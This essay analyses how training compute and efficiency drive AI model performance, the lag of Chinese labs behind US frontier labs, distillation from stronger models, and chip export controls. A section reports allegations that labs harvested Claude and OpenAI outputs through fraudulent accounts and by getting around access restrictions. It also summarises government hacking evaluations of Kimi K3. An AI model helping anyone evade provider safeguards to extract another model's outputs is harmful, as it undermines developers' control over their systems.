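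These results are compatible. Two random models might differ tenfold in compute, and an equal difference in efficiency can easily offset that. Shared progress and the largest developer effect, a factor of 60.5, together have the same effect as about 450 times the compute, which is far too little to offset a 5,000-fold difference in compute. A lab can therefore match an old score with far less compute than it first took, even though setting a record still requires far more.

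But the frontier comparison is between models released about a year and a half apart. Competing models released at the same time usually differ in training compute by a factor of about ten, which is worth 0.79 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues found a larger spread in efficiency among models from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, which is worth about 1.3 in log-odds. Knowing that one lab used ten times another's compute for a run therefore helps predict which model will score higher, but doesn't settle it.

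The published shares of 80 to 90% also depend on the choice of starting point, because log-odds have no natural zero. The shares for the two models, 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5, match a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the regression predicts a score close to zero. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%. The changes in the table don't depend on this choice, so they are the better evidence.

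### DeepSeek's 2.3 and Microsoft's 60.5

Surprisingly, the regression estimates that DeepSeek, which is famous for efficiency, is only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, while Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. The differences from the small developers aren't statistically significant for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. With the slope held fixed, the 95% interval for DeepSeek runs from about 0.6 to 8 times the small developers' efficiency, and the one for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550 times. The regression can't rank these four companies, which matter most in the debate about chips.

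Microsoft's lead also depends on which models are in the comparison. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression again on the 61 larger models from major developers. Their coefficients give these efficiencies relative to DeepSeek:

| Developer | All models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 0.17 |
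| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |

Among larger models, Microsoft's advantage almost disappears, and DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta. These figures are weak evidence because there are so few models per company. Still, Microsoft's drop suggests that its 60.5 reflects skill at making small models score well on this exam.

Microsoft trained its small Phi models on large amounts of synthetic text. Epoch AI cites this example from *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* to argue that such data can reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the synthetic text resembles exam material, the gain on an exam like MMLU-Pro will be larger than the gain in ordinary use. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a well-known benchmark, and a regression on one benchmark cannot separate the effect of that tuning from an improvement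 in training efficiency.

Distillation has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The student's compute total leaves out the teacher's training run. Whether it should is debatable, since the teacher may have other students and users, but a lab that has to train its own teacher still needs that compute. The regression attributes the benefit of distillation to the developer's skill or to the individual model.

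DeepSeek's low figure has another likely cause. The data put V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. That is what the rule of six gives with all of V3's 671 billion parameters:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Counting only active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 18 times less. If Mertens and colleagues did count total parameters, they made DeepSeek's best model look 18 times less efficient than it was, and other mixture-of-experts models in the sample may have the same problem.

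### Two doubtful compute figures

The same error undermines Mertens and colleagues' main check on the frontier result. Their compute figures for closed models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, come from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, so they repeated the analysis without those models. This made V3 the top model in the last period, and they found that compute was still the main source of the rise from Llama 2, contributing 1.5 in log-odds.

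Calculated from active parameters, V3's training compute was only about four times that of Llama 2 70B, which at the same slope predicts a rise of 0.5 in log-odds. The two scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, are 1.8 apart in log-odds, so compute would explain roughly a quarter of the rise. The published table gives the rise as 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, while the components it lists add up to 1.2. Correcting the data would also change the slope, so a quarter is only a rough figure, but the check no longer supports the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

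The data's compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP, also looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time at its full 8-bit peak, could do only 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the range is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶. An older Epoch AI table lists 6.4 × 10²⁵, labeled a low-precision estimate.

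If we use the range from the hardware, compute explains between 68% and 89% of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which is close to the published claim. That range also shrinks the single-model change in the table from −1.3 to between −0.2 and −0.7, so GPT-4.5 still looks less efficient for its developer than Llama 2 was for Meta, but by a smaller margin.

The slope matters more. It is 0.47 for the larger models from major developers, instead of 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a 50% score only to 61%. With this slope and the hardware-based compute range, compute explains 40 to 52% of the rise. Shared progress among these models had the same effect as increasing compute about 51 times, rather than 7.5 times. Compute is still the largest single factor, by a small margin.

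Either slope could be wrong. Random errors in the compute figures make a fitted slope too flat, and the larger models have the worst compute data. But labs give their biggest runs to the methods that did best in smaller tests, so some of the effect of better methods shows up as an effect of compute, which makes the slope too steep. Methods that help large runs more than small ones also make the slope steeper. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80 over time, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

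A theoretical calculation favours the lower slope, 0.47, over 0.79. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives from the Chinchilla scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute. For a model that already gets most questions right, a slope of 0.79 implies about 8 times, and 0.47 implies about 30. The derivation makes a big simplification by treating every token of an answer as an independent chance to go wrong.

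None of these versions measures the effect of a lab's compute stock, because the equation includes only the compute used in final training runs. It attributes any benefit from experiment compute to the developer, or to shared progress once other labs have copied the methods. A lab's chips may therefore matter more than the compute term suggests, even if that term is too large.

### Big runs that disappointed

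Several of the largest training runs of 2025 produced models that weren't clearly the best, which is odd if compute explains so much of the difference between models. GPT-4.5 is the usual example. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as "a big disaster".

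*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, disputes the view that GPT-4.5 failed. The post compares it with the eight Llama 3 text models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Because Meta's methods hardly changed between them, these models show how scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, and it did as well as the Llama trend predicted for that increase, or better.

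On the combined capability scale from Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a rise of 0.49. Their formula predicts a rise of 0.39 from ten times the compute, so the extra compute did improve the model. But methods at the frontier were improving by about 0.3 a year, which should have added almost another 0.6 over the two years between the models. GPT-4.5 was roughly as good as its compute implied for a model built with 2023 methods, but weak for one built with 2025 methods.

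OpenAI then released GPT-5, which scores 2.65 even though its training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Until late 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. In Epoch's illustration, the new methods use $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training to match what once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

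OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 small because it lacked the time and experiment compute to do this, as it was under pressure from competitors and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch expected later models to be larger again.

xAI's models are harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, about twelve times its estimate for GPT-4o. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, and on the combined scale it tied with OpenAI's o3 at 2.51. Epoch thinks o3 used less than three times the compute of GPT-4, or under about 6 × 10²⁵. If so, xAI probably needed several times as much compute for the same result. The figures for Grok 4 rely mostly on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was another very large run that didn't clearly beat its rivals.

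GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 are reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out models of this kind because their data don't include the compute a model uses while answering. When they added back ten reasoning models, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest driver. The 80 to 90% figure therefore describes a period that was ending when their data stopped. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

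### Knowledge and mathematics

The results also depend partly on the exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, Mertens and colleagues still found that compute explained about three-quarters of frontier performance. But shared progress was equivalent to 11 times as much compute instead of 7.5 times, and the spread between models from a single company was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a much sharper contrast using models released up to March 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted a line of these scores to one period's models and checked whether the next period's models stayed below it.

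On MMLU-Pro, the best score available for a given amount of compute hardly changed, and newer models beat the earlier best about as often as chance would predict. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, mostly for models with a lot of compute. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

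This supports the view that compute dominates on MMLU-Pro, but it isn't independent evidence, because both teams took most of their scores from the same public leaderboard. It also makes extending the result to other skills risky. Larger models trained on more text store more facts, but better training can teach even a small model to solve mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 fits this pattern, since it nearly matched o1 in competition mathematics but was far behind in factual recall.

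Tests with a maximum score can also hide differences between models. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a lab whose training budget never grows will eventually catch up with one whose budget grows exponentially, as long as both have access to better hardware and algorithms. The gap closes because the leader runs out of points to gain. But a rise from 95% to 97.5% halves the number of errors, which matters to someone who needs an agent to complete a thousand steps without a mistake. The regression avoids this problem by using log-odds, which have no upper limit, but comparisons of raw scores don't.

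Repeating the analysis on today's best models would require training compute figures that their developers don't publish. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index in September 2026 with a score of 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable was ahead in software engineering and Astra in mathematics. Without knowing how much compute went into training each model, outsiders can't tell whether compute or method explains those differences.

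## Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

A lab that is short of chips can invent better methods, copy other labs' methods, or train its models on a stronger model's answers. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether these three routes could make up for having a tenth of a leading lab's compute. It judged each route by whether it helps the lab with less compute more than the leading lab. If a new method makes both labs three times as efficient, the leading lab still has ten times the effective compute.

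### Inventing and copying

Epoch AI thinks that invention, if anything, favours the richer lab. A richer lab can test more ideas, and some methods, such as the Transformer, help large runs more than small ones. It can also outbid poorer labs for staff; early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers have had plenty of good ideas too, inventing V3's compressed memory and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

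Copying a system takes fewer resources than inventing one, and it can be quick. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but that is doubtful. Its figure of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP implies that each of the team's 64 V100 chips had a peak of about 30 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed 125 trillion for the same chip when it estimated the compute for OpenAI's image model, and using that number here would raise the total to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice AlphaFold 2's. RoseTTAFold is good evidence that outsiders can copy quickly, but not that copying saves compute.

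Reasoning models spread faster still. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 within months, and Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. But Anthropic is one of the richest labs, so this kind of copying doesn't close the gap between labs with more and less compute. American labs can also copy DeepSeek, which publishes far more than they do. A lab that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, and if that takes three months, the leader has had three more months to advance.

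### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the only route that clearly helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek tested this method by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens), most of them generated by R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (contest mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
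|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's compute for each token of pretraining. It scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA, where guessing would get 25% of questions right. The largest student has nearly as many active parameters as R1, so training it takes nearly as much compute per token, and it still scores nine points lower than R1 on GPQA.

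The students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score than models that hadn't learned from R1, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Distilling can therefore save a lab far more compute if it wants one narrow skill than if it wants a generally capable model.

The best evidence on broad ability comes from Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since the models were the same size, the rule of six implies that it also used a sixth of the compute. Its developers made other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have saved.

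OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The gap is clearer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks, where GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 144.2. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so GPT-5 mini is about five months behind GPT-5.

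Savings of several times are plausible, but a broad tenfold saving is doubtful, partly because distillation can't replace pretraining. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. Almost all of the student's compute goes into its own pretraining, where it learns most of what it knows. A lab that wants a model to work through long tasks also has to run its own reinforcement learning, and the leading lab can refuse to sell access to its strongest model.

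### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each lab. The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models.

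| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through network addresses, payment patterns and metadata that matched the profiles of senior staff. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

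Anthropic, which supports chip export controls, argued that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its numbers support this claim much better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. MiniMax collected perhaps thirty times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students, and Lambert thinks that much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek collected less text than it used for those students, and the amount was tiny compared with the 33 trillion tokens it used to train V4-Pro.

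The 150,000 exchanges with Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's efficiency, though DeepSeek may have got more from them than the token count suggests, since it had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out reasoning step by step. DeepSeek may also have used accounts that Anthropic missed, or other labs' models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

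### Why better efficiency doesn't close the gap

People often assume that cheaper training must erode the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, showed why it needn't. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe such gains with two functions:

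performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

Here f_h turns dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a turns operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. When either one improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more labs can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Every budget, including the largest, also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

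Suppose a leading lab has 1,000 units of training compute, a second lab has 100 and a university group has 1. Some new ability takes 3,000 units with today's methods, and efficiency triples every year. The leader gets the ability after one year, the second lab after just over three, and the university group after just over seven. By the time the second lab gets there, the leader can do what would take 30,000 units today. All three can do more than before, but the leader still has ten times the second lab's effective compute.

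This simple version assumes that spending stays constant, all labs have the same methods, and each lab uses only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending fastest, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and have grown more secretive about their methods. Both changes widen the gap. But followers can narrow it by paying to use a stronger model, downloading one or stealing one. A leader's advantage also shrinks in tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits.

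Their main concern was safety. If the largest labs are the first to build models with dangerous abilities, governments and companies have some time to prepare before many others can build such models. The amount of time depends on how long a follower takes to catch up.

### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a follower has 1/G of the leader's training compute and equally good methods. Each year its compute grows g times and its efficiency a times. After t years its effective compute has grown by (g × a)ᵗ, so it can match the leader's present model when that equals G:

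t = ln G ÷ (ln g + ln a)

If training efficiency triples each year and the follower's compute doesn't grow, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.1 years (2.303 ÷ 1.099) to reach the leader's current effective compute. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports it has for frontier training runs, the lab needs about 10 months (2.303 ÷ 2.708). Higher estimates of efficiency growth shorten both times.

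| Efficiency gain per year | Time if compute is flat | Time if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (pretraining) | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10 (all training) | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16 (cheapest model at an existing level) | 10 months | 6 months |

The 16-fold annual rate, the median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, best fits a follower's situation and already includes savings from distillation. A lab whose compute stayed flat could take much longer than the table suggests. At the 1.6- to 1.9-fold annual rates that researchers found for fixed compute, it would need between 3.6 and 4.9 years to make up a tenfold gap.

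These are the times needed to match the leader's current model, and the leader will have a better one by then. If both labs' compute grows fivefold and their methods improve threefold each year, the follower stays 10 months behind. If the follower's compute grows only threefold, it starts about 13 months behind and falls almost three months further behind for every year the leader advances.

The assumption that both labs have equally good methods could be wrong in either direction. A lab with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it may start with worse methods, but distillation can compensate. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, the tenfold gap becomes 3.3-fold and the lag falls from 10 months to about five.

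The formula also treats efficiency gains as equal at every scale, though some are larger for bigger runs. It leaves out the months it takes to train and release a model. G is a ratio of training compute, which can differ a lot from the ratio of the labs' chip stocks, because a lab with a tenth of the chips can devote a larger share of them to one run. Doing so leaves it fewer chips for experiments and users.

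### The measured lag

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones on the ECI by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag fits a tenfold compute gap with efficiency growing tenfold a year and a fivefold gap with efficiency tripling each year equally well, so the lag alone can't show which is right.

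Estimates of the lag in spring 2026 depended on who was testing. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests use questions that aren't public.

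| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

V4-Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on well-known exams but does far worse on tests that are harder to prepare for. That makes a lag of eight months more believable than one of two months, though a different set of tests could easily change the estimate by a few months.

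If V4-Pro equals GPT-5, comparing their training compute also gives a rough estimate of how fast followers become more efficient. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek would therefore have matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 15-fold a year. But if GPT-5 took only a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, the gain falls to about threefold a year.

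Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, equivalent to about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures can differ because the best score rises in jumps, so the time since a closed model first reached a given score may be longer or shorter than the trend implies.

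### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. K3 scored 57 on a combined index of benchmarks, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that Opus 4.8 had come out only 49 days before K3, but then argues against taking such scores at face value. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its own *Kimi K3* that the model trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

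How far K3 trails varies widely with the task. It came first in a contest where people vote on website code, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers tried K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome. K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so an average of 20 times.

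The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weak hacking results. K3's uneven results resemble those of the Qwen students, which kept more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and K3 was also weak in mathematics, where distillation usually works well. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and puts it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thinks Moonshot is less far behind in post-training than in pretraining. Six months is only a judgement, but it fits the mixed results better than seven weeks does.

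Tech Buzz China estimates K3's pretraining at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan did for LongCat. That is over twice V4-Pro's total. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how much compute it took to train Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't use K3's lag to test the formula.

K3 also illustrates the access effect. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Because Moonshot planned to let anyone download K3, this ability could soon spread well beyond labs with large budgets.

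### The lag at the end of 2026

DeepSeek (2026) released its newest model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September. It uses 8 billion active parameters to read text and 16 billion to write it, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, and DeepSeek reports that it gets better results. DeepSeek has been replacing V4-Pro with it until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready, so each answer now takes much less computing. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists a score of 45 for an October update, but this isn't comparable with K3's 57, which comes from an older version of the index. Neither score measures a lag in months.

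Percentages in the news are even less helpful. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June and called that a record low, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. A 3% gap can be trivial or enormous depending on the test. V4-Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics exam and 34 points behind in software engineering.

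The best evidence from 2026 therefore puts Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind. That is less than the 10 months the formula gives for a tenfold compute gap when efficiency triples each year. Either the leading Chinese labs use more than a tenth as much compute in their training runs as their rivals do, or their efficiency more than triples each year, partly through distillation.

Growth in compute and access to stronger models both came under pressure in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and other models to new limits on renting chips abroad and to OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation. Moonshot expects its release interval to double to a year if it loses all its foreign compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown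 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to its average lag even if every release came as close to the frontier as K3. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, only two more than the average from 2023 to 2025.

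## Does a shortage of chips make labs more efficient?

Some critics of US policy think the shortage of chips is one reason Chinese labs have stayed so close to the frontier. Brookings wrote in January 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation." On this view, a lab that can always add chips has little reason to use them carefully, while DeepSeek's engineers couldn't simply add more and so found savings that American labs had missed. In an op-ed that month, quoted in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025), Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the export restrictions. In February, Angela Zhang (2025) added that these innovations would let Chinese firms challenge America's technology giants.

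Brookings also expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, and then to have both plenty of computing power and efficient methods. This prediction combines a claim about software with one about hardware. If a shortage improves software, labs with fewer chips should get better models from the same training compute, using methods that address specific limits of their hardware and that labs with more chips lack. If a shortage also leads China to build a rival chip industry, Chinese labs should move money and engineers to domestic chips faster than they would have without the controls.

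Even if both claims are true, the controls may still have slowed China down. A lab that loses nine-tenths of its chips has to become ten times as efficient to make up for the loss. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency was a reason to lift the controls.

### Results from equal compute

The regression by Mertens and colleagues is too imprecise to show whether a chip shortage makes labs more efficient, and its results for larger models are mixed. In its estimates, DeepSeek was much more efficient than Meta, which fits the claim that a shortage leads to better software. But Alibaba, which faces the same export controls, wasn't, and OpenAI was more efficient than DeepSeek.

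In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, guessed that even the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the leading foreign labs because of their model designs and training methods. He guessed that their data doubled the requirement again. The export controls had then been in force for 21 months. DeepSeek released V3 five months later, so it may have closed much of the gap quickly.

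Liang reportedly made a more flattering comparison in 2026. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang Yushuo, 2026) describes minutes of an investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek trailed the leading American labs by 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. If this means that DeepSeek matched models 12 to 18 months old with a twentieth of the compute, efficiency rose 7- to 20-fold a year. That range includes the 16-fold median in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, so DeepSeek's gain is about what one would expect of any follower.

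### Methods and hardware limits

DeepSeek clearly adopted two of V3's methods, DualPipe and the limit on servers per token, to cope with the H800's slow links. But V3's chips did no more useful work per hour than Meta's H100s, so the savings most clearly due to the export rules only made up for the efficiency lost to those rules.

V3's biggest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the arithmetic needed on any chip. DeepSeek published the first version of that design in January 2024, three months after the United States banned sales of the H800. Its researchers probably began the work while the company could still buy those chips legally.

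The origin of V3's compressed memory is unclear. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources, which fits the software claim. But he also said the idea came from a young researcher who was reviewing how attention mechanisms had evolved and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

Other efficiency gains at Chinese labs have no obvious link to a shortage of chips. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a different optimizer had doubled how efficiently the company's models learn from each token. That improvement would be just as useful to a lab with plenty of chips.

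DeepSeek also had a reason to care about efficiency before the controls existed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that trading firms like DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, invest in unusual data-centre engineering because a few nanoseconds can decide whether a trade makes money. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, months before the first controls. Allen told Congress that this trading background is evident in some of DeepSeek's methods.

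### Did richer labs have the same methods?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and traces each to the paper that introduced it. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 listed for V3. Barnett thinks even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. Anyone who read the literature could therefore have learned most of V3's methods, but outsiders can't check which of them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using.

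A rich lab can also know about a way to save compute and decide not to use it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts one to keep training stable. A lab with far fewer chips would have found that choice much harder to make, so Meta's decision is good evidence for Brookings' argument.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, made the same argument at the event where Yang spoke. He said labs short of chips have to design algorithms and infrastructure together, while very rich labs have little incentive to. Liang said something similar about American labs and costs, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of an unofficial record.

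Both men run Chinese labs, and they may underrate their rivals' incentive to use compute efficiently. A method that cut OpenAI's computing needs by a tenth would have been worth about $1.6 billion in 2025, and the company would have had plenty of uses for the freed chips. Kahn quotes Miles Brundage, a policy expert who had recently left OpenAI, as saying that everyone would prefer more compute for training, for experiments and for letting a model attempt a problem many times.

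### Fewer chips, fewer experiments

A shortage of chips also limits the experiments researchers need to run to find more efficient training methods. Lin said that Qwen used the vast majority of its compute to serve customers, while American labs had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute in total and put a huge amount of it into research. His team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

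Barnett's figures suggest that this may matter less than it seems. Researchers with only eight H100s could have run the published experiments behind about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which is weaker than claiming they speed it up. He counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed ideas and many later tests at larger scale. The amount of hardware used to develop these innovations has also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation will take around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

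Under Cotra's formula, a lab with the same staff as a richer lab but a tenth of the experiment compute works at 0.316 times the pace. For it to find savings almost as fast as the richer lab, scarcity would have to lead it to devote three times as large a share of its people and chips to looking for them (3 × 0.316 ≈ 0.95). It would then have much less left for other research.

Scarcity may therefore affect what a lab works on more than how fast it learns. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly at OpenAI, said at the same event that once a new approach exists, Chinese labs can improve on it with very few chips. He was less sure that they could lead with an approach of their own, and he attributed this more to a reluctance to take risks than to a lack of chips.

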